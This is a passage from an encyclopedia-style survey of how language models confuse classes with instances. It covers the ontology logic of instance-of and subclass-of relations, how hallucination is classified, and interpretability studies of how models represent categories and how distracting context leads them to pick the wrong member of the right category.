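# Confusion of classes and instances in language-model outputs

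## Classes, instances and the ways they are confused

Class-instance confusion is an error in which a language model puts a class, such as "dog", where an instance belongs, such as Rex, one particular dog, or the reverse. No single research field studies the error under this name, and the evidence comes from linguistics, knowledge engineering, research on the internals of models, and tests of machine-readable output. Many of those studies were designed to measure something broader.

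Language models can confuse classes with instances in prose, ontologies and structured data. Suppose a user mentions that Rex is a beagle and asks for a profile of him, and the model writes "Rex loves to follow a scent." Beagles generally do, but the user didn't say whether Rex does. An ontology is a formal description of the classes in a domain and the relations between them. *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* (Funk, Hosemann and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 offered Yale University as a subcategory of Ivy League university, as if Yale were a kind of university rather than a single one. Now suppose a program gives a model a template for records in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, and asks for Rex's record. The program needs `{"name": "Rex"}`, but the model returns the template itself, `{"type": "object", "properties": {"name": {"type":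 "string"}}}`.

### Two relations that English runs together

A class is a category that can have members, and an instance of a class is one of its members. Rex is an instance of beagle. Beagle is a subclass of dog, which means every beagle is also a dog. Dog is an instance of species, because a biologist counting species would count dog as one of them. Species is therefore a metaclass, which is a class whose members are classes.

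English uses "is a" both to put an individual in a class ("Rex is a beagle") and to put a narrower class inside a broader one ("a beagle is a dog"). *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) reports that earlier researchers named this ambiguity as one cause of class-instance errors in Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit. Ontology builders add to the confusion by naming classes in the singular, "dog" rather than "dogs", which makes a class look like one thing. Teaching slides from the University of Manchester (2004) call this practice perverse.

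Grammar offers some help in telling instances from classes. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018) note in *Instantiation* that proper nouns typically express individuals and common nouns express categories. They add that linguists have long studied hypernymy, the relation between scientist and person, but have paid much less attention to the relation between Marie Curie and scientist. WordNet, a large dictionary database, began with relations between categories and only later gained a separate relation for individuals.

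A class is still a class however specific it is. The University of Manchester slides give the example of the class of golden retriever bitches from one kennel's 2003 litter. Halo, the dog in that class, is an instance of it.

### What follows from each relation

The difference matters because the two relations support different inferences. Description logics, the family of formal languages behind most ontologies, define both in terms of sets. In the notation of *Reasoning within Fuzzy Description Logics* (2011), an instance is an element of a set (∈) and a subclass is a set that lies inside another set (⊆). For Rex:

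Rex ∈ Beagle, Beagle ⊆ Dog, Dog ∈ Species

Two rules follow, and Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, give both as part of the intended meaning of Wikidata's relations:

- Subclass-of chains: if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C, then A ⊆ C.
- Instance-of passes up through subclass-of: if x ∈ A and A ⊆ B, then x ∈ B.

The instance-of relation is not transitive. If x ∈ A and A ∈ M, x may or may not be a member of M. For example, Rex is a dog and dog is a species, but Rex is not a species.

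If a model gets one link wrong and writes Dog ⊆ Species instead of Dog ∈ Species, every dog becomes a member of Species, and a program that counts species will count Rex and every other dog in the database. If it makes the opposite mistake and writes Beagle ∈ Dog instead of Beagle ⊆ Dog, the program can no longer infer that Rex, a beagle, is a dog. A count of dogs will then leave out all the beagles and include the breed itself as one dog.

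Applying the rules correctly to a false premise can still produce a false conclusion. *OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models handle ontologies, illustrates chaining with the Plant Ontology: testa is a subclass of seed coat, seed coat of seed, and seed of plant embryo, so testa is a subclass of plant embryo. The logic is valid, but the premises, and therefore the conclusion, look doubtful, since a seed coat is a part of a seed and not a kind of seed.

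Metaclasses add further levels. Patel-Schneider and Doğan call a class first-order if none of its instances are classes, second-order if all its instances are first-order classes, and so on. Dog, for example, is first-order, and species is second-order. In their example from commerce, the fifth-generation iPad Air is a first-order class whose instances are physical devices, iPad is a second-order class whose instances are models, and model series is a third-order class. A class with any members can have at most one fixed order. A few very general classes have no fixed order, such as entity, which includes everything.

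*Wikidata Constraints on MARS (Extended Technical Report)* (2020) proposes a simple check that no item is both an instance and a subclass of the same other item. The check would catch many mistakes, but it needs an exemption for classes like entity. The class dog is an instance of entity because it is itself an entity, and a subclass of entity because every individual dog is one too.

### Ontologies, schemas and where the analogy stops

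Ontologies usually keep statements about classes apart from statements about individuals. *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation* describes the standard division. The TBox (for "terminological") holds general definitions of concepts and the relations among them, and the ABox (for "assertional") describes a specific situation. Beagle ⊆ Dog goes in the TBox and Rex ∈ Beagle in the ABox. Dog ∈ Species fits neither box comfortably because it treats a class as an individual. The Web Ontology Language, the main standard for writing ontologies, does allow metaclasses, which are classes whose members are classes.

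Once the two kinds of statement are separated, software can test the facts about individuals against the general rules. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object. In the example's TBox, nothing is both a person and equipment, every robot is equipment, and only equipment can belong to a person. Someone then enters by mistake that Bob, a person, belongs to Robby, a robot. Bob would have to be equipment, which contradicts the TBox, so the software can report the error. This kind of test can miss class-instance confusion. Recording Yale as a subclass of Ivy League university, for example, need not contradict anything, because an ontology may contain a class with no known members.

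A schema is a formal description of the fields and value types that a data object must have. It relates to the object roughly as a class relates to an instance, and the technical vocabulary encourages the comparison. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft internet standard for writing schemas, defines a schema as describing a set of documents and calls any document that passes its test an "instance" of the schema. The counterpart of a metaclass is a meta-schema, which the JSON Schema project's glossary defines as a schema that describes other schemas. This is possible because a schema is itself a piece of JSON.

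The analogy is limited because a schema's members are documents, whereas the members of the class dog are animals. Under the rules of Dusseault and colleagues, validation may depend only on the schema and the input, so `{"name": "Rex"}` passes whether or not Rex exists. A document can also pass without describing the intended kind of thing. In a post on modelling inheritance, JSON Schema (2023) builds a schema for computer peripherals that narrower schemas for mice and keyboards can extend. The peripheral schema accepts any object that has a name, so it would accept Rex's record.

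Unlike the class of dogs, which is not itself a dog, a schema can be a valid instance of itself. The template that came back in place of Rex's record requires an object whose name, if it has one, is text. The template is itself an object with no name field at its top level, so it meets its own requirements. Whether a piece of JSON counts as a schema or as plain data can also depend on its position. According to the JSON Schema glossary, `{"type": "string"}` normally describes any piece of text, but under the keyword `const` it is a value to match exactly.

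### Hallucination

Most writing about false output from language models uses the word hallucination for fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source given to the model. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true.

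Hallucinations are usually divided into those that contradict the source and those that go beyond it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji, Lee, Frieske and colleagues, calls the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic. In its example of an intrinsic hallucination, a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. The source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination, which may be correct and even useful as background.

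*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that this division assumes a single explicit input as the source, whereas people now mostly use models for open-ended requests. The paper also describes a 2024 proposal to separate factuality from hallucination. Under that proposal, judging factuality requires an outside authority, while hallucination is a mismatch with the evidence that the model should have used. How some class-instance confusions are classified depends on which definition is chosen.

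### Five forms of the confusion

| Form | Example of the error | What the output should have been |
|---|---|---|
| An individual recorded as a class | Yale University is a subclass of Ivy League university | Yale University is an instance of Ivy League university |
| A class recorded as an individual | Beagle is an instance of dog | Beagle is a subclass of dog |
| A class's typical trait given to an individual | "Rex loves to follow a scent," when the source mentions only his breed | "Rex is a beagle," or a remark about beagles in general |
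| One case's trait given to the class | "Beagles are afraid of thunder," from a note about Rex | "Rex is afraid of thunder" |
| A schema returned for data | `{"type": "object", "properties": {"name": {"type": "string"}}}` | `{"name": "Rex"}` |

The two errors that move a trait between levels are hallucinations. If the source mentions only Rex's breed, the sentence about scents is an extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true. If the source adds that Rex has lost his sense of smell and ignores every trail, the same sentence contradicts the source and is an intrinsic hallucination. The sentence about thunder also goes beyond its source, but it is harder to prove false. It is a generic (a general statement about a kind that tolerates exceptions, such as "birds fly"), so one calm beagle does not refute it.

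Yale's misplacement is better described as an error of representation, because the information may be right but the output has the wrong logical form. "Yale is an Ivy League university" is true. The main listing prompt that Funk and colleagues describe asked for subcategories in a comma-separated list, so a reply consisted of bare names and the relation came from the question. They suggest that the error may count as a specific form of hallucination, which is reasonable on the broad definition, since "Yale is a kind of Ivy League university" is false. The distinction is still worth keeping because fixing this error requires changing the relation, and more facts about Yale would not help.

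Recording a class as an individual is a representation error for the same reason. People also make both mistakes. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) describes how people corrected laboratory centrifuge from an instance to a subclass of laboratory equipment, and Chemical Markup Language from a subclass to an instance of markup language.

A schema returned in place of an instance is the clearest case of an error that is not a hallucination. It contains no claim about Rex, and every character of it may be copied from the prompt, so it would score fairly well on a test of faithfulness to a source.

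### Scrabble and the purpose of the model

In some cases, whether something is a class or an instance depends on what the ontology is for. Funk and colleagues list both Yale and Scrabble among GPT-3.5's errors. The model made Scrabble a subcategory of word game, and they regard it as a specific instance. Their judgement about Yale holds for nearly any purpose, because there is only one Yale. But Scrabble exists in many copies, so an ontology could also treat it as a class with those copies as its instances.

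In an encyclopedia of games, Scrabble would be an instance of the class word game. A toy library has to track who has borrowed each box and which tiles are missing from it, so the boxes are the instances and Scrabble is their class. Word game then means the class of all boxes that contain a word game, and Scrabble is a subclass of it. A designer who wants to keep both titles and boxes can make word game a metaclass, with Scrabble as an instance of it and the boxes as instances of Scrabble. Wikidata similarly has iPad models as instances of iPad, and individual devices as instances of each model.

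Protégé's *First ontology guide*, which accompanies a program for editing ontologies, uses wine to explain how to decide whether something is a class or an instance. Instances are the most specific things a knowledge base represents, and the application determines how specific they are. For pairing wine with food, Sterling Vineyards Merlot is an instance. For a restaurant's inventory, the individual bottles may be the instances, and for records of separate vintages, Sterling Vineyards Merlot becomes a class with the vintages as its members. The guide adds that terms that form a natural hierarchy should be classes, since only classes can have anything beneath them. A catalogue that files junior and travel editions under Scrabble would therefore have reason to make Scrabble a class, even if the catalogue never includes physical copies.

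The same problem occurs with the word "disease", which, according to *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024), can mean either a kind of illness or one person's case of it. The first meaning belongs in a medical textbook and the second in a patient's record.

Funk and colleagues accept the general point elsewhere in their paper. They write that whether an ontology should divide goats first by breed or by use depends on the use case, and that a human has to decide. Their main prompts for listing subcategories do not specify a use. GPT-3.5's placement of Scrabble is therefore wrong for the encyclopedia and right for the toy library.

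## How language models represent kinds and individuals

Developers train a language model to predict text without first giving it a list of classes and their members. Whatever it encodes about dogs, beagles and Rex is a by-product of getting better at prediction.

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the vectors to calculate how probable each possible next word is. Training adjusts the numbers so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. Suppose the training text contains "the beagle barked" and "the terrier barked". Training makes "barked" more probable after both nouns, which is easier if the two nouns have similar vectors. Words such as "leash", "vet" and "puppy" also appear near both nouns, and each shared context pushes their vectors closer together. The word "dog" occurs in many of the same contexts, so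 its vector ends up nearby even if the training text never states that beagles and terriers are dogs.

### Why similarity is not enough

Researchers usually measure how alike two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is the same in either order, so it cannot show that a beagle is a kind of dog rather than the reverse. A high score can mean that one word names a member of the other's class (Rex and beagle), that one class lies inside the other (beagle and dog), or that the two only resemble each other (beagle and terrier).

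A similarity cut-off doesn't separate pairs of members of the same class from pairs made up of a member and its class. Gupta and colleagues measured similarities among vectors that word2vec, a 2013 program for learning word vectors, had produced from 100 billion words of news. Two members of the same class, such as Marie Curie and Einstein, had an average similarity of 0.22, while a member and the noun for its class, such as Marie Curie and "scientist", averaged 0.16. Two individuals in general averaged 0.05, so the vectors clearly contain information about classes. But a search for the words closest to Marie Curie would tend to return other scientists before "scientist".

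*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restates the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's argument that representing things as patterns of features isn't enough to identify individuals. If Felix is represented only as a pattern of fur, four legs and a tail, then the same pattern occurring twice can't show whether the system met Felix twice or met two similar cats. Marcus requires a permanent identifier for each individual, separate from its current features. In text, a name partly serves as this identifier, but names are ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues mention Albert Smith, a name shared by various politicians, cricketers and footballers, all of whom word2vec blends into one vector. Current language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a name, using the words before it, which gives them a way to distinguish the Albert Smiths.

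### The 2018 test of instance-of

Gupta and colleagues' *Instantiation* comes closer than the other work here to testing the instance-of relation by itself. It predates today's language models and used fixed word2vec vectors, so it is best read as history. The researchers took 5,469 correct pairs from WordNet, such as Mumbai and city, covering 4,750 individuals and 577 classes. They trained small classifiers to predict from a pair's two vectors whether the first item is an instance of the second. A classifier trained like this on a model's internal vectors is called a probe.

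The researchers matched each correct pair with four kinds of incorrect pair and tested each kind separately. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted pairs that were correct with the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepted. A perfect score is 1, and a classifier that accepted every pair would get 0.67.

| Wrong pairs to reject | Example | Linear classifier | Neural network with one hidden layer |
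|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pair in reverse order | city, Mumbai | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two individuals of a similar sort | Mumbai, Vicksburg | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Wrong class, drawn from all classes | Mumbai, statesman | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Wrong class of a similar sort | Mumbai, residential area | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The first two rows require the classifier only to tell individuals from classes, and even the linear classifier did this well. The last two rows require it to match an individual to the right class. On these, the linear classifier did worse than accepting every pair, and the neural network barely beat that baseline when the wrong class was similar to the right one. The neural network's mistakes mostly came from confusing relatedness to a class with membership in it. The network that did best on the hardest mixtures of wrong pairs classified the novelist Edna Ferber as a composer and the Cheshire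 Cat as a writer, presumably because the cat often comes up in discussions of literature.

The researchers removed every word that appeared in both the training and the test pairs. Otherwise, a classifier could learn that a word like "city" is often a right answer without using any information about the individual. When they put the shared words back, the same network's score on similar wrong classes rose from 0.69 to 0.83.

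Part of the difficulty was that the vectors for a class's members formed a loose cloud, and the vector for the class noun usually lay outside it. When the researchers replaced the noun's vector with the average of known members' vectors, the score for similar wrong classes rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on the 159 classes with at least five members. The researchers caution that this may reflect how people use names and common nouns rather than a difference between individuals and classes as such. People write "a scientist" and "scientists say", but they rarely write "a Marie Curie".

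None of the wrong pairs consisted of a subclass and its broader class, such as scientist and person, so the study did not test whether a classifier could tell instance-of from subclass-of. A classifier probably could have done this easily in most cases, because the first word is a name in instance-of pairs and a common noun in subclass-of pairs. Even these old vectors therefore contained most of the information needed to distinguish the two relations.

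### How a tree can come from word counts

A class hierarchy has more structure than a set of clouds, and that structure also shows up in word vectors. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain why. Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i,j) the probability that words i and j occur near each other. They work with a table M whose entries are

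M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

An entry in the table is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. Earlier research showed that word2vec's vectors can be built from the table's leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and the leading ones account for most of what is in the table.

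1. Words that are closer in WordNet's tree occur together more often. On average, M(i,j) falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between i and j, so the theory replaces the real counts with a function of that distance.
2. In a tree where every class divides into two, swapping the two branches below any class leaves all the distances unchanged, and so leaves M unchanged.
3. Because of this symmetry, the eigenvectors come in two types. One type gives the same number to all words on the same level. The other type belongs to a single class, and is positive on one branch below it, negative on the other and zero everywhere else.
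4. The leading pattern for a taller branch accounts for at least as much of the table as the leading pattern for a shorter one, so broad divisions come before narrow ones.

In a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom, the first eigenvector has the same sign throughout. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and found that word2vec vectors matched the predicted patterns much better than the same vectors with their words shuffled. The same was true of the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, although the proof covers only word2vec-style vectors.

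Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that in Gemma the step from a class to its subclass is nearly at right angles to the class's own vector. Their explanation was that this arrangement is useful because it lets a model switch from "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal". Nava and Wyart got nearly the same angles from their idealized word counts alone. A neat hierarchy in the vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model has any special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

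In the theory, the similarity between two words does not reveal which word is more general. Bird is two links from both organism, its broader class, and fish, its sibling, so the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to this tree gives both pairs the same value, about 0.17. The level-by-level eigenvectors do preserve some information about how general a word is.

Other measures do have a direction. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats a class as a bundle of attributes. For each attribute, such as having feathers, Xiong finds a direction in the model's vector space that separates the things that have it from the things that don't. The score for "A is a kind of B" is then a weighted average over the attributes m:

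Inclusion(A, B) = Σ φ(B_m) σ(A_m) / Σ φ(B_m)

Here A_m and B_m measure how far A and B point in the direction of attribute m. The function φ turns B's value into a positive weight, and σ turns A's value into a number between 0 and 1. Eagles have the feathers and eggs that are prominent in "bird", so eagle scores well as a kind of bird. Bird scores worse as a kind of eagle, because not all birds hunt. On WordNet's animals, using vectors from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered the hierarchy with an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for a simpler method based on averages. Xiong relied on another model, GPT-4o, to choose the attributes and label which words have them.

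The score fixes the problem of direction, but it doesn't distinguish instances from classes. A particular eagle in a zoo has feathers, so it would pass the test for being a kind of bird, just as the class "eagle" does. Xiong tested the method only on classes.

### Learning a taxonomy of invented words

A model tested on real words may have already read the answers during training. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing all the words. They added text about these words to the continued training of two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion).

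The tree has eight invented words at the bottom, arranged in four pairs that form two groups of four. Each branching point has two properties that pass down to every word below it. Two words in the same pair therefore share six properties, words in the same group of four but different pairs share four, and words from different groups of four share two. The training text contains sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", in 30 different phrasings. The text contains no category names, so a model can infer the tree only from which properties the words share.

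For the first 5,000 of 10,000 training steps, four of the 32 passages in each batch were about the invented words and the rest were ordinary text. One of the words, say bisder, also had an extra property, "chubbles bragely", which the text never attached to its partner in the pair, ruper. The researchers tracked three probabilities as training went on:

- **Memorization** is the probability of "chubbles bragely" after bisder, which the training text did state.
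- **Induction within the category** is the probability of the same property after ruper, which the text never stated.
- **Induction across categories** is the average probability, after ruper, of extra properties that the text attached only to words outside the pair.

All three rose together at first and then separated, with memorization highest, induction within the category next, and induction across categories lowest. This order held for the rest of the invented text. Removing the shared properties from the text, so that nothing marked bisder and ruper as a pair, eliminated the gap between the two kinds of induction, which shows that the models had been using the category even though nobody had named it.

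The category also appeared in the models' internal representations. Before the extra training, grouping the eight words by the similarity of their vectors did not produce the correct tree. Afterwards, it produced exactly the correct tree for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and nearly the correct tree for the 160-million-parameter Pythia. But the structure did not last by itself. Both the memorized facts and the pattern of induction had faded within a few hundred training steps after the invented text ended.

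The gap between the two kinds of induction was larger in models that were first trained on more ordinary text. With the amount of invented text held constant, the gap shrank as model size increased. Larger models also memorized the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on categories when it can store every fact separately. This result comes from small models and a fixed amount of data. Developers normally increase data along with model size, so it doesn't show that today's largest models rely less on categories.

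Models that had learned one grouping of the words learned a conflicting one less well than models that had not learned the first. Examples in the prompt were more effective at changing the grouping. With enough of them, the models extended new properties according to the prompt's grouping instead of the one from training.

Sobotka and colleagues call induction within a category "correct", which it is in their design because the words in a pair are alike in every other respect. With real individuals, the same tendency can cause errors. If a model is trained on text in which Rex the beagle is afraid of thunder, and it then predicts the same of another beagle, it has treated a fact about one dog as a fact about the breed. The probabilities in this experiment can't distinguish this error from correct induction, because the text doesn't establish whether bisder is an individual or a kind. Like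 a name, bisder takes no article, but in their own illustration Sobotka and colleagues put dog and rose in the same position and call them instances, although each is a class. In this design, "is an animal" would also count as one more shared property, like having muscles.

### The same word in two grammatical classes

If a model encodes an item and a class, one might expect the item's vector in that class to be the sum of the two. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested this on words that can belong to either of two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged a word's vectors over many sentences for each class and split the averages into parts:

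average for item i in class c = overall average + item effect + class effect + interaction

The item effect is what "walk" has in common across its noun and verb uses, and the class effect is what verbs have in common. The interaction is what is left over. Suppose each vector is a single number, and "walk" averages 3 as a noun and 9 as a verb, while "talk" averages 1 as a noun and 3 as a verb. The overall average is 4. "Walk" averages 2 more than that, and so do verbs, so the two effects predict 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 1.

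In the last layer of six models, the item effect accounted for 66 to 85 percent of the variation for nouns and verbs, the class effect for 4 to 8 percent, and the interaction for 10 to 24 percent. In Pythia 1.4B, a probe trained on what remained after the item and class effects were removed still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with an accuracy of 0.94, and subjects from objects with an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Information about a class is therefore partly specific to each word, and a probe that uses one direction for the whole class will miss some of it. Some of the interaction may not come from the language, since small networks trained on an artificial language without interactions developed a measurable one in 45 percent of runs, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

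These classes are grammatical, and "walk" is a word, not an individual, so the study provides no direct evidence about Rex and beagles. The method could be applied to that question by splitting the vectors for "dog" into those where the word names a class, as in "the dog is a domesticated species", and those where it refers to one animal, as in "the dog is asleep". This would come much closer to measuring how a model separates classes from instances.

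### Recovering a relation and using it

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) include named individuals in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, which studies hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. For Babe Ruth, they take the vector at the end of the name in an earlier layer and the vector for "baseball player" in a later layer. They approximate the model's computation from the first vector to the second with a linear function, averaged over eight examples. Inverting that function gives each parent, such as baseball player, a direction among the vectors of its children.

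The accuracy test checks whether the direction that best fits a child's vector belongs to the right parent. The causality test checks whether the direction affects what the model predicts. It subtracts the direction for baseball player from the vector for a baseball player's name, adds the direction for soccer player, and checks whether "soccer player" becomes more probable than "baseball player".

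For people, accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 across the four models, and causality from 0.25 to 0.69. Random directions of the same size almost never changed the prediction, so the choice of direction matters. Models therefore encode which class a named person belongs to, and in many cases that information influences their output.

The study does not separate class membership from other relations. It writes "Babe Ruth ⊂ Baseball Player", using the subclass sign instead of ∈, and uses the same sign for dolphins and cetaceans. Its place examples add a third relation, since Tokyo is part of Japan, not an instance or a kind of it. The study treats all three as links from child to parent. The accuracy test also offers only parents from the right level of the hierarchy, so it measures whether a model identifies the right class, not whether it identifies the right relation.

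In Sakata and colleagues' hierarchy of people, the lower step goes from a person to an occupation (instance-of), and the upper step goes from an occupation to a broader group (subclass-of). They normally fit a separate function for each step, but they also tried one function for both. With the shared function, accuracy for people fell from 0.89 to 0.78 in Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 0.92 to 0.96 in Llama 3.2 3B. The shared and separate versions also used differently filtered training examples. The comparison wasn't designed to test whether the models handle the two steps differently, and its results don't settle that question.

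The researchers also tested whether changing an entity's class changes its broader classes too, as it should, since an instance of a class is also an instance of every class above it. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. This example applies the rule to part-of relations, where it often failed. Across all the hierarchies, 1,400 of the model's 4,035 predictions that should have changed did so. In most of the failures, the model's top answer stayed the same.

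A probe can also succeed even when intervening on the model's vectors hardly changes its behaviour. For organisms, Qwen3 14B had an accuracy of 0.80 and a causality of 0.12, so the right parent was readable from its vectors, but changing the direction rarely changed the prediction. The model might still use this information in some nonlinear way that the method misses. Causality also varied with the prompt for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.51 for people with a multiple-choice prompt and 0.77 with plain sentences of the form "X is a Y".

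There is evidence that language models encode category structure for real words, invented words and some named individuals. It doesn't show that a model distinguishes instance-of from subclass-of relations when it writes. To show that, researchers would need to find a difference between the model's internal representations of, for example, Yale and "liberal arts college", both of which fit under "college or university". They would then need to alter that difference and see whether Yale moves from a list of examples to a list of kinds. None of these studies did this, and none examined whether a model selects a class before it selects a member.

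## How a model gives the wrong member of the right category

A language model can correctly identify that a question requires a language, a date or a person and still name the wrong one. This error is closely related to class-instance confusion but isn't strictly a case of it, because the question requires an instance and the answer is one. It can happen when the prompt contains an irrelevant sentence, or when the question is about an individual the model has no information about.

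### How a Honda changed the language of a film

In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how irrelevant sentences affect a model's answers. Given the prompt "The original language of A Secret was" (A Secret is a film), Meta's Llama-3 8B answers "French". If the prompt begins with "Honda Civic, produced by Honda.", the model answers "Japanese", although neither "Japanese" nor "Japan" appears in the prompt.

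Cheng and colleagues attribute this error, which they call class-based misgeneralization, to the model combining the right class of answer, taken from the question, with a feature of irrelevant context. Here the question requires a language, and the context mentions the Honda Civic, a car model that dates from 1972 and comes from Japan. Of these features, only the country leads to a language, which gives "Japanese". The class determines which feature is useful, so before a question about a place, the same Honda sentence makes "Japan" more likely.

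The model's answer to a question can change with the sentence that precedes it. Asked for the language of the film A Hunting Accident, the model answers "English". If the question follows "Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera", it answers "Italian", and if the question follows a sentence about a Toyota, it answers "Japanese". Sometimes the preceding sentence happens to suggest the correct language, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model worked it out from the question.

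Cheng and colleagues drew about 27,600 queries from ParaRel, a collection of facts covering 39 types of relation, such as a product's maker or a person's employer. They sampled up to 100 statements from each relation to use as contexts and paired each query with about 3,900 of them, for a total of 106 million prompts.

| Model | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Answers that changed |
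|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.2% | 43.1% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 57.1% |

Accuracy fell only slightly because many of the changed answers cancelled out or made no difference to the score. Llama-3 8B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 11.5 percent of prompts, and from a wrong answer to a right one on 7.4 percent. On about another 19 percent, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

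Not all of these changes are class-based misgeneralization. To find the ones that the context caused, Cheng and colleagues looked for candidate answers that were among the model's top three with the context but outside its top ten without it, such as "Japanese" for A Secret. Such a candidate was Llama-3's first choice in about a quarter of all prompts. The rest of the changed answers, roughly a third of them, were already in the model's top ten without the context.

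The researchers then annotated 500 of these context-driven candidates by hand. They found that 81.6 percent reflected an identifiable feature of the context, 84.4 percent belonged to the class the question called for, and 71.0 percent did both. In one failure, a question about a continent followed a sentence about Lee Jong-hyun, a South Korean. The candidates "South" and "Korea" reflect the context, but neither is a continent.

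If the two properties were unrelated, about 69 percent of candidates would have both (0.816 × 0.844), so the 71.0 percent figure adds little to the two separate rates. The closeness of these numbers is compatible with the proposed mechanism, in which the class comes from the question and the feature comes from the context. But the evidence for that mechanism has to come from the high separate rates and from what happens inside the model.

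The researchers also restricted answers to capitalized words. This made it easier for the model to give an answer of the right class when the correct answer was a language or a place. It also prevented the model from answering "languages" where it should have named one, so the experiment could not show whether the model would give a class instead of an instance.

### Class first, member later

If the proposed mechanism is right, a model should settle on "language" before "Japanese". Cheng and colleagues looked for this order with a method called the logit lens. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every word. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rough reading of what the model would predict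 if it stopped there.

For a prompt that puts the Honda sentence before a question about the film Tow Truck Pluck, the readings from Llama-3 8B's 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) go roughly as follows:

1. From layer 16 to layer 23, the top word is often "languages".
2. "English" first takes the lead at layer 20 and holds it from layer 24 to layer 30.
3. "Japanese" comes out on top only at the end of layer 31.

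Averages over 2,000 prompts show a similar sequence. Words for the class score highest in the early layers, and scores for specific answers begin to rise around the middle layers. The question's answer and the context's answer compete mainly between layers 17 and 24. When the context's answer wins, its score overtakes that of the question's answer by layer 24.

The class words also come first without the irrelevant context, and adding it hardly changes their scores. The model therefore seems to find the class as a normal step in answering a question, and the Honda sentence interferes later, when the model selects a member.

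These readings are better evidence about the middle layers than the early ones, because the researchers report that the top words below about layer 15 are not interpretable. They scored each class by the highest-scoring word in a list, which had 21 words for places, and the maximum of 21 scores will tend to be higher than the score of a single answer. In the Honda example, "languages" may also appear partly because the question contains the word "language". A more direct test, which Cheng and colleagues did not try, would be to change the class inside the model from language to country and see whether "Japanese" changes to "Japan".

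### Two pathways to the answer

They did intervene on the choice of member. They used activation patching to trace where each answer comes from. They first ran the model normally and stored its internal vectors. They then added random noise to the words "Honda Civic" and "Honda" and ran the model again. They repeated this noisy run many times, each time restoring the stored vector for one word at one layer, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. A large recovery shows that information about Honda passes through that point. They did the same for the film's title.

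The results suggest two pathways. One collects information about the title from around layer 8. The other carries information about Honda to the last word of the prompt from layer 17 onward. Both are active whichever answer wins, and the outcome depends on their relative strength. In prompts where the context won, the peak effects (differences in log-probability) were 2.28 for the context's pathway and 1.10 for the question's. In prompts where the question won, they were 1.25 for the context's pathway and 1.37 for the question's.

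The researchers then blocked one pathway at a time in attention, the operation that moves information between words in a model. They first stopped the last word of the prompt from attending to the context at layers 17 and 24. Of 1,000 prompts that had produced a context-driven answer, 465 switched to a question-driven one, as in a change from "Japanese" back to "French", and 407 kept a context-driven answer. They then blocked attention to the question in 1,000 prompts that had produced a question-driven answer. Of these, 225 switched to a context-driven answer and 704 kept a question-driven one. The numbers were similar for Mistral and Pythia.

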